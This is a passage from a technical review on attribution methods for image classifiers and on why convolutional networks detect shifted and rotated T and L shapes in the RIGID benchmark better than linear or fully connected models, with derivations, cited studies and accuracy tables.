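In *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues extend activation patterns to networks with many layers. They start with a linear model with weights (1, −1) and a disturbance in both inputs. They show that three established methods (DeConvNet, Guided BackProp and layer-wise relevance propagation) don't produce the correct explanation even for linear models. They argue that a method should work on a linear model, the simplest neural network, before anyone relies on it for a network with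 millions of parameters.

Every unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so every unit has its own activation pattern, which is the covariance between its inputs and that sum, divided by the variance of the sum. Kindermans and colleagues estimate these patterns from training data. Many units replace negative sums with zero, and for these units Kindermans and colleagues estimate one pattern from the inputs that give a positive sum and another from the rest.

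An ordinary gradient computation works back from the output to the pixels, multiplying by the weights of the active units in each layer. PatternNet, the first of the paper's two methods, makes the same backward pass with the units' activation patterns in place of their weights. The result estimates the signal in the image to which the network responds. PatternAttribution instead uses the product of each weight and the matching entry of the activation pattern, and its result estimates how much each part of the signal contributes to the output. In the two-channel example, the gradient is (1, −1). PatternNet gives (1, 0), and PatternAttribution gives (1 × 1, −1 × 0), which is also (1, 0).

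For a linear model of the RIGID images, PatternNet gives the ordinary activation pattern and has the same problem. In a deeper network, the set of active units changes from image to image, so the map can change too. But each unit's pattern stays fixed and averages over many training images. For example, a unit in a fully connected network that responds to a T in one place will probably also respond to Ts a few pixels away and to Ls that overlap the same pixels, so its activation pattern blends all of these into a blurred patch. This blending should be weaker in convolutional networks, because they use each small filter at every position and its pattern can be estimated from patches all over the image.

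Clark and colleagues found that PatternNet and PatternAttribution performed worse in the RIGID task than in non-linear tasks with fixed shapes. They also noticed that the two methods tended to recover the complete shapes of both classes. This helps when both shapes appear in fixed places, but not when an image contains only one of them in a random place.

### Activation patterns around a single image

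Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen combine a local fit with an activation pattern in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, first obtains local weights w from LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient. It then applies these weights to real training images, counting images similar to the explained one more heavily. Let h(x) be a simplified version of an image, such as its patches, or simply its pixels. The output of the local fit is ỹ = w·h(x), and the map is

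a = Cov_Π[h(x), ỹ] / (Var_Π[ỹ] + λ).

The subscript Π means that each training image is weighted by its similarity to the image being explained, and λ keeps the result stable when there are few similar images. The result is the activation pattern of the local fit. Gjølbye and colleagues use the output of the fit instead of the true labels because a map based on the labels would explain the task rather than the model.

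They illustrate the method with a non-linear problem that has three inputs:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The class is the sign of s₁s₂. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂ because the disturbance d cancels. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), so the suppressor x₃ usually has a nonzero slope. Multiplying this gradient by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives (s₂, s₁, 0), because the contributions of d cancel. The scores for x₁ and x₂ still depend on the example, as they should in a local explanation.

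This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, so strictly it applies when the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, all inputs vary about equally and independently, and the formula returns the local weights, including the suppressor's. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal gave x₃ almost no importance. A user still has to choose a neighbourhood wide enough to reveal how the disturbance links the inputs but narrow enough to remain local.

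Moving shapes make this choice harder. Gjølbye and colleagues state that PatternLocal assumes some consistency or alignment across images, an assumption they consider reasonable for medical scans with standard views but doubtful for natural photographs. The published version of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* adds a test on electrical recordings from the scalp, where each channel comes from an electrode in a known place. The pixels in RIGID images do not correspond in this way from one image to the next.

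A narrow neighbourhood contains too few images to estimate a covariance for 4,096 pixels. With one or two training images of a T per placement, even allowing a shift of one pixel in each direction gives only about 13 images, so the estimate would be mostly noise.

If the neighbourhood is wide, most of its images have the shape in a different place from the image being explained. The covariance between two pixels then depends only on the distance and direction between them, except near the borders. Multiplying the local weights by such a covariance matrix applies the same blur to every map. The blurred map can still follow the shape, but only because the local weights already do. The training images add no information about where the shape is in this image.

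Even so, the blur can remove some suppressors. In smoothed noise, a model may put positive weights on the shape and negative weights beside it to cancel the background. Neighbouring background pixels are correlated, so multiplying the weights by the background's covariance can undo this cancellation and recover the shape. But the dataset's covariance also reflects the shapes in all their placements, which adds a halo around the result.

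These effects may explain why PatternLocal helped on RIGID images without solving the problem. With a fully connected network, it beat the other attribution methods, but simple edge filters matched or exceeded it in smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width of the neighbourhood by comparing maps of validation images with the known masks. This is impossible for photographs whose correct pixels are unknown.

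## How convolution and pooling detect a shape anywhere

A detector for a moving shape must account for every place the shape could be. For a known shape in white noise, probability theory gives the detection rule with the fewest errors, and that rule has the form of a small convolutional network.

### The best detector in white noise

Suppose an image x consists of a known shape a at an unknown placement g, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel. For one particular placement, the probability density of x is proportional to exp(−‖x − ga‖²/2σ²), where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. Dividing this by the density of noise alone, exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²), leaves

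exp((x·ga − ‖a‖²/2)/σ²),

because moving the shape does not change ‖a‖². Zhou, Li and Anastasio (2020), in *Approximating the Ideal Observer for joint signal detection and localization tasks*, use a more general form of this ratio for a signal at one given location.

The detector does not know the placement, so it has to average over all of them. As Perry, Weed and colleagues (2017) explain in *The sample complexity of multi-reference alignment*, images of a randomly shifted signal in white noise follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one centred on each shifted copy. The ratio for the whole mixture is

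Λ(x) = E_g[exp((x·ga − ‖a‖²/2)/σ²)],

where E_g is the average over placements. If T and L are equally frequent, the rule with the fewest errors computes Λ once for each shape and picks the shape with the larger value. The two shapes have the same ‖a‖² if we ignore the blur, so this term cancels, and the rule takes four steps:

1. Slide a template of each shape in each of its four orientations over the image, and record the match x·ga at every position.
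2. Divide each match by σ² and take its exponential.
3. Add up the results over all positions.
4. Answer T if the total for the four T templates exceeds the total for the four L templates.

The network convolves the image with eight filters, applies a non-linear function, pools the results, and passes them to a linear classifier with weights of 1 and −1. For the RIGID images, each filter covers 12 by 8 pixels, so the network has 8 × 96 = 768 weights. The linear model that fails at the task has 4,096.

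When the shape stands out clearly, the exponential of the best match is so much larger than the others that it nearly equals the whole sum. The detector can then just compare the best T match with the best L match. In white noise at the benchmark's signal weight of 0.575, each pixel of the shape stands out by about 10.8 noise standard deviations. The closest L shares 48 of a T's 64 pixels, so the correct template's match exceeds that L's by about 30 standard deviations on average, and the best detector almost never makes a mistake.

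For correlated Gaussian noise with covariance matrix K, the template a/σ² becomes K⁻¹a. In smoothed noise, this template also puts weight on the suppressor variables beside the shape, so the best solution for moving shapes uses them too.

A network isn't given these templates and has to learn useful filters from images labelled with the class but not the shape's placement. Zhou and colleagues show why the usual training procedure can produce such filters. The output that minimises the average cross-entropy (the general form of the logistic loss) is the true probability of each class given the image, which depends on the image only through the likelihood ratios. A network that is flexible enough and has enough data can therefore approach the best detector.

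### What the linear model lacks

Expanding the exponential for a weak signal separates the part of the best detector that a linear model can compute from the part that it cannot:

Λ(x) ≈ c · (1 + E_g[x·ga]/σ² + E_g[(x·ga)²]/(2σ⁴) + …),

where c = exp(−‖a‖²/2σ²) is the same for both shapes. The first-order term is the match between the image and the average of the shape over all placements. With wrap-around, this average is the same for T and L, so the term cancels. It is also the only term that is linear in the pixels.

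The second-order term contains products of two pixel values. Its average over placements depends on how many pairs of squares the shape has at each distance and direction. With blocks of one pixel, both shapes have six pairs:

| Pair of squares | T | L |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 3 | 3 |
| Two apart in a straight line | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal neighbours | 2 | 1 |
| A chess knight's move apart | 0 | 1 |

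The first two rows cancel. What remains of Λ_T − Λ_L is proportional to

(sum of x_i x_j over diagonal neighbours) − (sum of x_i x_j over knight's-move pairs),

where the second sum includes only the knight's moves that occur in some orientation of the L. For an image without noise, this difference is 2 for every T and 0 for every L. The higher terms of the expansion mainly determine where between these values to put the threshold.

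Because the first useful term is quadratic, shapes that can be anywhere quickly become hard to tell apart as their contrast falls. Halving the contrast reduces the separation between the classes, measured in noise standard deviations, to a quarter, compared with half for a shape in a fixed place.

Some pairs of shapes differ only in higher terms. An L and an upside-down L, for example, have the same pairs of squares at every distance and direction, so a detector needs products of three pixels to tell them apart at unknown positions. Perry and colleagues describe the same sequence for recovering an unknown signal from many noisy, shifted copies. The average over copies gives only the signal's mean value, and products of two values show how strongly the signal resembles shifted versions of itself. Products of three values determine almost every signal up to a shift.

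Learning from faint images therefore requires many copies. Perry and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as ‖a‖²/σ² and prove that, when it is low, the number of copies needed grows with the cube of its inverse. A tenfold lower ratio requires about a thousand times as many copies, compared with ten times as many when the signal is strong. This requirement also applies to methods based on the likelihood. *Likelihood Maximization and Moment Matching in Low SNR Gaussian Mixture Models* (Katsevich and Bandeira, 2020) shows that maximising the likelihood of faint signals amounts to matching these averages one after another, starting with the simplest. In *A Fast Approximate Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Low SNR Multi-Reference Alignment* (2026), the leading term of each update is likewise a product of three values. The T and L are an easier case because they already differ at the second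 order, and because the RIGID shapes in white noise are not faint.

### Two filters that separate T from L

On clean images with pixel values of 0 and 1, a network needs only two filters to tell the shapes apart. Each looks at a window of 2 by 2 pixels and computes

ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1),

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. In the first filter, x_i and x_j are the top left and bottom right pixels of the window. In the second, they are the top right and bottom left. The result is 1 if both pixels are on and 0 otherwise, which for such images is the same as the product x_i x_j. The network adds up the results of both filters over the whole image and answers T if the total is above 1.5.

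```
T          L

# # #      # # #
. # .      # . .
```

In the T, the first filter responds once, to the left end of the bar and the square below its middle. The second filter also responds once, to the right end of the bar and the same lower square. All other windows contain at most one of the two pixels in the filter's pattern and give zero, so the total is 2.

In the L, the first filter does not respond, because the pixel diagonally down and to the right of each square is off. The second filter responds once, to the middle of the bar and the square below its left end, so the total is 1.

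Shifting a shape moves these responses to other windows but does not change their number. A quarter turn exchanges the two diagonals, so the T still activates each filter once and the L activates only the other filter:

| Shape | First filter | Second filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, any orientation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| L, bar horizontal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L, bar vertical | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One filter would not be enough, since an L with its bar vertical gives the first filter the same total as a T. The ReLU is also needed, because without it each filter's sum over an 8 by 8 image with wrap-around would be 8 − 64 = −56 for both shapes. Adding x_i + x_j over all windows counts every bright pixel twice.

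Two small changes adapt the network to the RIGID images in white noise. The blocks there are 4 pixels wide, so the two pixels that each filter compares should be 4 rows and 4 columns apart. Replacing the −1 with −1.5 suppresses the response to a single bright pixel plus noise. If we ignore the blur and scale the images so that the shape has a brightness of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09. A T then contains 32 pairs of bright pixels that each contribute about 0.5, totaling about 16, and an L contains 16 such pairs, totaling about 8. Noise changes these totals by about 1 or less, so a threshold of 12 separates the shapes almost perfectly.

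### Pooling and the number of filters

Pooling combines the responses of one filter at several positions into a single number. Global pooling covers the whole image, while local pooling covers small windows and keeps a coarser map of the responses. The sum or average measures how often and how strongly a feature occurs, while the maximum measures only the best match. Global maximum pooling can also distinguish a T from an L with the two filters above, because a T activates both and an L activates one.

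Convolution makes the response map move with the shape, and global pooling then discards the position. Farrell and colleagues calculate how much classification capacity remains. Their lemma about averages shows that a linear classifier that must ignore shifts can use only an object's average over all shifts. For raw pixels, this average is one number, the mean brightness. For N filters, it is N numbers, the mean response of each filter, so each filter adds one dimension in which objects can differ. In the two-filter network, every T lands on (1, 1) up to a constant factor and every L lands on (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a straight line can separate the Ts from the Ls.

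An object here means an image together with all its wrap-around shifts. If P objects receive labels at random, the fraction of labellings that a linear classifier on N filters can achieve is

f(P, N) = 2^(1−P) · [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)],

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is 1 as long as there are no more objects than filters, and exactly one half when there are twice as many. With 20 filters, a classifier can achieve 97 percent of the labellings of 30 objects, 50 percent for 40 objects and 8 percent for 50. For large N the drop becomes so steep that the layer can sort almost any set of fewer than 2N objects and almost no larger set. (A threshold counts as one additional filter.)

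On images of 10 by 10 pixels, N filters produce 100N numbers. The limit is 2N objects because every shift of an object must receive the same label. Without that requirement, the limit would be 200N.

The layer needs a non-linear function because the theorem assumes that the averages have no special relationship to one another. The mean response of a linear filter is the sum of its weights times the mean brightness of the image, so adding more linear filters would add no information.

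Farrell and colleagues tested the formula by passing 40 random images of 10 by 10 pixels, each with three colour channels, through a layer of random filters followed by a ReLU. They varied the number of filters and counted how many of 100 random labellings logistic regression could fit. They repeated the test with 20 photographs and VGG-11, a convolutional network already trained to classify small photographs, after changing its convolutions to wrap around at the borders. In both tests, the fraction of labellings that could be fitted agreed with the formula. With ordinary borders, the capacity was somewhat higher but still grew in proportion to the number of filters.

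Local maximum pooling lowered the capacity, as the theory predicts. For example, taking the maximum of each pair in the pixel row 1 1 0 0 gives 1 0, with a total of 1. Shifting the row by one pixel gives 0 1 1 0, whose maxima are 1 1, with a total of 2. The pooled total therefore depends on how the shape lines up with the pooling windows. In two dimensions, windows of 2 by 2 pixels can produce four versions of every object, and the classifier has to label all four correctly. Farrell and colleagues prove that this leaves between a quarter and all of the original capacity. Local averaging does not lower the capacity because the total stays the same when the shape shifts.

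Global averaging doesn't lower the capacity either, and it makes training easier. A classifier trained on the averages needs only one view of each object, because all shifted views of an object have the same averages. Global maximum pooling, however, may lower the capacity.

Capacity measures which labellings some set of weights could achieve, but training may not find those weights. *An Optimization and Generalization Analysis for Max-Pooling Networks* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2020) analyses training for a simplified version of the task. Each image has n patches of d values. One patch at a random position contains the pattern of the image's class, and the others contain distracting patterns that occur in both classes. The network has a convolutional layer, a ReLU, global maximum pooling and a linear classifier.

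With enough filters, this network can fit any labelling of a set of images, where the number of images grows exponentially with d, so it could in principle memorise its training data. But Brutzkus and Globerson prove that gradient descent, applied to one layer at a time, learns to classify new images from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Their proof requires patterns that do not overlap with one another and always fill exactly one patch. The T and L share most of their pixels and can cross patch boundaries in any grid, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

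### Signals at unknown places in medical images

Researchers who evaluate medical scanners have compared linear models, convolutional networks and the best possible detectors for years. To measure how well a scanner's images allow someone to find a tumour, they use computer programs called model observers in place of doctors. The ideal observer uses the likelihood ratio, and no detector can outperform it. The Hotelling observer is the best linear observer and has the same weights as linear discriminant analysis.

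*Approximating the Ideal Observer and Hotelling Observer for binary signal detection tasks* (Zhou, Li and Anastasio, 2019) tested these observers on simulated images of 64 by 64 pixels. The background had broad, bright lumps at random positions, and half of the images also contained a small, faint blob. The blob was always round and in the centre in one task, and was an ellipse with a random position, angle and width in another.

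The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that an image with a blob gets a higher value than an image without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. With the blob in the centre, the Hotelling observer scored 0.808 and a convolutional network 0.907. When the blob could be anywhere, the Hotelling observer dropped to 0.508 even though the noise was only half as strong, while the network scored 0.853. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ideal observer by simulating hundreds of thousands of possible backgrounds for each image. The network reached about 95 percent of the ideal observer's efficiency, which corresponds to an ideal AUC of about 0.86.

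Unlike the T and the L, the two classes in this experiment differed in average brightness, because the blob adds light. But a background lump adds about 27 times as much light as the blob, and the number of lumps varied from image to image, so brightness was nearly useless for telling the classes apart.

The network for the moving blob had 13 convolutional layers of 32 filters each, a maximum-pooling layer and a final linear layer. Zhou and colleagues weighted its last filter maps by the final layer's weights and added them up. The blob was easy to see in the resulting map, although it was almost invisible in the image.

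A linear model gets worse gradually as the number of possible positions grows. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns*, Reith and Wandell (2019) placed a small striped patch at one of up to 16 fixed positions and measured the contrast each detector needed to detect it. Going from one position to 16 halved the sensitivity of both the ideal observer and ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, while the sensitivity of a linear classifier fell to about a quarter. This drop would be expected if the linear classifier added up 16 separate templates. Its response to the patch would stay the same, but it would collect noise from 16 positions instead of one, which would make the standard deviation of the noise √16 = 4 times as large. With thousands of overlapping positions, as in the RIGID task, the templates also blur into one another.

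Applying a linear template at each position and keeping the best match avoids this problem. The "scanning" Hotelling observer does this, so it is a convolution followed by maximum pooling. It is the ideal observer for locating a signal if all positions are equally likely and the images follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance under every hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested it on backgrounds that are not Gaussian. The observer had to decide whether a blob was present and, if so, at which of nine positions. Its score was the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct localisation against the rate of false alarms. Random guessing scores about 0.06.

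| Task | Score | Linear observer | Convolutional network | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blob in the centre, lumpy background | AUC | 0.808 | 0.907 | about 0.91 |
| Blob anywhere, lumpy background | AUC | 0.508 | 0.853 | about 0.86 |
| Blob at one of nine positions, lumpy background | Localisation | 0.530 (scanning) | 0.711 | 0.713 |
| Blob at one of nine positions, clustered background | Localisation | 0.637 (scanning) | 0.749 | not computed |

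The linear template scores far above chance when it scans the image, but the network does better because it can also learn what the backgrounds look like. The clustered backgrounds, which imitate the texture of mammograms, were too complex for the simulation method that gave the ideal score in the other tasks.

The same study found that the ideal observer located a blob better with a sharper but less sensitive scanner, and detected whether a blob was present better with a blurrier but more sensitive one. Detection can add up evidence from all positions, as in the average over placements, whereas localisation depends on one position standing out from the rest.

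More realistic backgrounds are harder for a single template because they contain structures that look like the target. *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* (Jonnalagadda, Barufaldi and colleagues, 2024) used simulated three-dimensional X-ray scans of breasts, some with a tiny calcification or a larger mass. A linear template did about as well as a convolutional network when the location was given. When the task was to search the whole image, the template was compared with every position and its best match was used. It was then significantly less accurate than the network. Most of its false alarms were at normal anatomy that radiologists did not look at. The radiologists looked more often and for longer at the places where the network raised false alarms. The network also matched or exceeded the accuracy of the 12 radiologists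 in two of the four search conditions.

Convolutional networks do not match the ideal observer on every pattern. When Reith and Wandell randomly rearranged the pixels of a striped image and used the result as a target in a fixed position, ResNet-18 was about 70 percent less sensitive than the ideal observer and also less sensitive than the linear classifier. Rearranging the pixels makes no difference to a linear template, but it destroys the local structure that small, shared filters can detect. The T and L suit such filters because a few neighbouring blocks are enough to distinguish them.

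Networks also need many training images to come close to the best detector. ResNet-18 matched it only with about 100,000 to 300,000 images, and the 2019 study of the moving blob used 100,000 backgrounds with fresh noise added throughout training. In *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method*, Zhou (2026) still cites the need for large training sets as a reason to reduce images to a few numbers before training. The RIGID task has only 36,000 training images, so a network may make many more errors than the best detector even where the shapes are plainly visible.

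## What convolution does not guarantee, and how other networks compare

Linear models fail at the RIGID task and convolutional networks succeed, but this doesn't show that the task requires convolution. The failure of linear models shows only that the output has to depend on the pixels in a non-linear way, and fully connected networks can do that too. Clark and colleagues write that shapes which shift and rotate often call for specialised networks, typically convolutional ones. However, convolution is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations, and common parts of convolutional networks make even the shift equivariance inexact.

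### Rotation

A convolution slides a filter to every position but does not turn it. Let w ⋆ x be the map of matches between a filter w and an image x, and let r be a quarter turn. Then

w ⋆ (r·x) = r·((r⁻¹·w) ⋆ x).

Turning the image therefore has the same effect as turning the filter the opposite way and then turning the resulting map. The map for w turns with the image only if w looks the same after a quarter turn.

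On clean images, a diagonal filter can separate T from L in one orientation but fail in another. Suppose all training images contain shapes with horizontal bars. The filter that detects a bright top left pixel and a bright bottom right pixel then separates the classes by itself, because it responds once to every T and never to an L. When the bars are vertical, it responds once to both shapes. A network with only this filter would classify every training image correctly, wherever the shape was, but would misclassify every vertical L as a T.

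A filter that looks the same from all four sides avoids this problem. Take a window of 2 by 2 pixels and compute

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2).

On clean images of these shapes, the result is 1 if three pixels in the window are on and 0 otherwise. A T contains two such bends and an L contains one, so the sum over the image is 2 for every T and 1 for every L, in all four orientations. This one filter is therefore enough to tell them apart. But it responds equally to horizontal and vertical edges, so a first layer made up only of such filters would lose information needed to recognize many other objects.

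Most networks instead learn several rotated copies of a filter. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe such copies in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that had learned to classify photographs. It contains families of units that detect the same feature, such as a curve, at different angles. The weights between two families follow roughly the same pattern at each angle. Nobody had built this symmetry into the network, so it had to learn each copy separately.

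Training encourages a network to learn such copies only if the training images show objects at different angles. Developers often add rotated versions of images to a training set for this purpose, a practice called data augmentation. The RIGID dataset needs no additions because it already contains about 4,500 training examples of each shape in each orientation. Training on them encourages correct labels for these shapes at these angles, but it does not guarantee correct labels for a new shape or for an angle of 45 degrees.

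Group-equivariant convolutional networks, which Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced in 2016, have the symmetry built in. For quarter turns, they work as follows:

1. The first layer applies every filter in all four orientations, which gives four response maps per filter.
2. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the maps turn as well, and each takes the place of the next one in the cycle.
3. A filter in a later layer has four slices, one for each map. To rotate this filter, the network turns every slice and moves it on by one place in the cycle.
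4. The last step pools over all positions and orientations, which makes the output invariant to both.

The rotated versions of a filter share their weights, just as ordinary convolution uses the same weights at every position. The ideal detector for white noise, for example, uses eight templates of 96 pixels each, or 768 weights. If the four orientations share weights, two templates, or 192 weights, are enough, although the network must still compute all eight sets of matches.

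The guarantee is exact only for rotations that map the pixel grid onto itself, and even then it can fail if a layer discards some of its responses. Suppose a layer keeps positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 in a row of eight. A half turn moves these to positions 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the layer keeps different responses after the turn. Full invariance can also be undesirable, since a network that ignores all rotations cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

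### Why even shift invariance is inexact

Summing each filter's responses over the whole image gives exact invariance to wrap-around shifts. Few practical networks are this simple, and three of their common features weaken the guarantee.

Subsampling is one reason a convolutional network's output may not move along with the image. Many layers have a stride of 2, meaning that they keep only every second response in each direction. If the image moves by one pixel, such a layer keeps the responses that it would otherwise have dropped. After n such layers, the output is certain to move along with the image only if the shift is a multiple of 2ⁿ pixels, which is 16 pixels for four layers. Other shifts can change the values of the responses as well as their positions.

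Another is zero padding. A filter near the border extends beyond the image, and many networks fill the missing pixels with zeros. If a 3 by 3 filter has all weights equal to 1 and every pixel in the image is 1, the response is 9 in the interior, 6 along the sides and 4 in the corners. The response map therefore marks the border even though the image is uniform. Later layers can carry this information inwards, so the network can use absolute location. *On translation invariance in CNNs: Convolutional layers can exploit absolute spatial location* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) describes this effect. In the RIGID task, a network could use this information to help distinguish an L from a T, because an L has, on average, slightly more of its pixels on the border.

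Leaving out the padding does not restore exact invariance. A 4 by 4 filter that stays inside the image covers a central pixel from 16 different positions but a corner pixel from only one. A shape near the border can therefore produce a smaller total response than the same shape in the centre.

The third feature is a final layer with separate weights for each position. The network that Clark and colleagues trained on 64 by 64 images probably has such a layer. It consists of four blocks, each with a convolution, a ReLU and max pooling. The filters cover 4 by 4 pixels, the pooling windows cover 2 by 2, and both move in steps of one pixel, so the network does no subsampling. Each convolution widens a unit's field of view by 3 pixels and each pooling layer by 1. A unit at the end of the fourth block thus sees

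1 + 4 × (3 + 1) = 17 pixels

in each direction. That is enough for a complete tetromino, which measures 12 by 8 pixels.

Clark and colleagues describe an output layer with two units after these blocks and mention no global pooling. Without global pooling, each output unit usually has a separate weight for each filter at each position. The last block has 32 filters. If the convolutions use padding to preserve the size of their maps, there are 60 × 60 positions, and the two output units have 230,400 weights in total. The four convolutional layers together have only about 10,900. Such an output layer could treat a T at the top left differently from a T at the bottom right, and only training would make it treat them alike.

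Clark and colleagues suggest that their convolutional network may do well on RIGID because the architecture is invariant to shifts and rotations. The architecture does not guarantee invariance to rotations or, without global pooling, to shifts. The network may instead do well because its filters share weights, so a shape anywhere in the image helps to train them.

Position-specific output weights are also easier to learn than position-specific weights on pixels. A unit's 17-pixel view can contain a whole tetromino in 6 × 10 = 60 positions per orientation. Each unit away from the borders therefore has about 360 of the 18,000 training Ts entirely within its view, and about as many Ls. A fully connected network has only one or two examples of each shape at each exact placement.

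A network that labels randomly placed shapes with high accuracy can still give the same shape different scores in different positions. Attribution maps for two placements of a T may therefore differ even if both labels are correct.

The network for the 8 by 8 images pads its convolutions with zeros and has pooling windows that move in steps of 2 pixels. Three such pooling layers shrink an 8 by 8 map to a single position. Unlike with global pooling, the final value depends on how the shape lined up with the windows in each earlier layer.

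### What fully connected networks lack

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) point out in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* that a fully connected network can express anything that a convolutional network can. It only needs a separate copy of each filter for each position, with all other weights set to zero. Copying the two diagonal filters for the 64 by 64 RIGID images would require 2 × 60 × 60 = 7,200 hidden units with about 29 million weights, all but 14,400 of them zero.

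The difficulty lies in finding such weights from examples. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, trace it to a symmetry of the training process. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels of all training and test images in the same way. Let P be the matrix that does this, and let W be the initial weights of the first layer. A second network that starts with the weights WPᵀ and receives the scrambled images computes the same values as the original network, because

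(WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx.

The two networks make the same errors, so each training step changes their weights in the same way, apart from the scrambling. If the initial weights are independent random numbers from one distribution, WPᵀ is as likely a starting point as W. On average, a fully connected network therefore learns scrambled images as well as ordinary ones. It has no built-in preference for patterns of neighbouring pixels and has to learn from the data which pixels belong together.

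Ordinary gradient descent from normally distributed initial weights has an even stronger symmetry, because P can be any orthogonal matrix, which may mix pixel values as long as it preserves lengths and angles. Clark and colleagues used the training method Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. This breaks the stronger symmetry but keeps the symmetry under scrambling pixels.

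One of Li and colleagues' theorems concerns a task similar to telling T from L. The images are rows of d pixels with wrap-around, all black except for two white pixels. In one class the white pixels are next to each other, and in the other one black pixel separates them. The pair can appear anywhere. A linear model cannot solve this task, because both classes have the same average image.

By the theorem, any learning method that treats scrambled images like ordinary ones needs at least d/10 examples to bring the average error down to 25 percent. For example, a test image might have white pixels at positions 7 and 8, when positions 8 and 9 were black in every training image. Swapping pixels 8 and 9 leaves the training set unchanged but turns the test image into one with white pixels at 7 and 9, which belongs to the other class. The method must then treat both images alike, so on average it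 gets one of the two wrong. With fewer than d/10 examples, at most a fifth of the pixels have ever been white. At least three fifths of all test images are then of this kind, so the average error is at least 30 percent.

A convolutional network with global pooling needs very few examples for the same task. If it classifies one pair of white pixels correctly, it classifies all shifted copies correctly, so it needs only one example of each class. Li and colleagues prove that log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples are enough for perfect accuracy with probability 1 − δ. Nine examples are enough for a probability of 99 percent. For an image with 4,096 pixels, the lower bound for the fully connected network is about 410 examples. The RIGID training set is much larger than that, but its images also contain noise and have two dimensions.

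Li and colleagues prove a larger gap for a task in which nothing moves. Each image consists of 2d independent, normally distributed values, and the label depends on which half has the larger sum of squares. The number of examples needed to get below a certain error rate grows with d² for learning methods with the stronger symmetry, but does not depend on d for a suitable two-layer convolutional network. This network adds up the squares within each half and only has to learn how to compare the two sums. The result therefore illustrates how the symmetry hinders learning more than it illustrates the benefit of detecting a shape anywhere.

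They also ran an experiment with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, labelled by whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks consistently did better on new images than fully connected ones, even though some of the fully connected networks had 10,000 units per hidden layer. This was true both for random noise and for photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection.

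### Local windows and shared weights

Convolution restricts a network in two ways. Each unit receives input from only a small window, and all positions share the same filter. A locally connected network has only the first restriction, so researchers can use it to separate the effects of the two.

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) compares the three kinds of network on a signal that can move. An image has k patches of d values each. One random patch contains either a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label indicates which. Every value also has independent noise with variance σ². The table shows how many examples each network needs to get below a fixed error, leaving out constants, logarithms and the common factor σ².

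| Network | Small windows | Shared weights | Examples needed | Value for k = d = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | No | No | At least k²d | 262,144 |
| Locally connected | Yes | No | Between kd and k(k + d) | 4,096 to 8,192 |
| Convolutional | Yes | Yes | At most k + d | 128 |

The last column is for a 64 by 64 image with patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Because constants are omitted, only the ratios between these values are informative.

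Lahoti and colleagues explain the differences by counting what each network has to learn. A locally connected network must learn the pattern's d values separately in each of the k patches, and only one image in k has the pattern in a given patch. A fully connected network must also learn which pixels form a patch, which multiplies the number of examples it needs by another factor of k. A convolutional network avoids both requirements because examples from all patches train the same filter.

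The theorem assumes a simpler task than RIGID. The pattern always fills exactly one patch, whereas a tetromino can lie across any patch boundary. More importantly, a linear model can sometimes solve the theorem's task. The two patterns are negatives of each other, so the class averages differ. If a linear classifier applies the correct pattern w* to every patch and adds up the results, its score is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of σ√k. With little noise, it is almost always right. The theorem therefore measures the advantage of sharing weights for a moving signal, separately from the non-linearity that T and L require. It is about simplified networks with one hidden layer, and its upper bound for the convolutional network comes from a specially designed training procedure with two updates.

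If the signal stays in a fixed place, small windows can matter more than shared weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz study labels that depend on a few neighbouring bits in a row of n bits, at a position that is unknown but the same in every example. They prove that gradient descent can train convolutional networks of moderate size to solve the task when about log n bits are relevant. The same argument works for locally connected networks, so sharing weights does not help here. Fully connected networks of moderate size fail on a hard version of the task, in which the label is the product of the relevant bits, each +1 or −1.

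This failure comes from the difficulty of the computation, not a shortage of examples. A fully connected network initially treats all sets of bits alike. If 6 of 64 bits are relevant, there are about 75 million possible sets, so the gradient gives hardly any information about which one is correct.

The number of weights does not explain such differences well. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained convolutional and fully connected networks of various widths and depths on CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks were clearly more accurate regardless of how many weights they had.

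### Accuracy on the RIGID images

The table gives the average accuracy of Clark and colleagues' fully connected and convolutional networks on RIGID test images.

| Image size | Background | Signal weight α | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | White noise | 0.575 | 88.9% | 100.0% |
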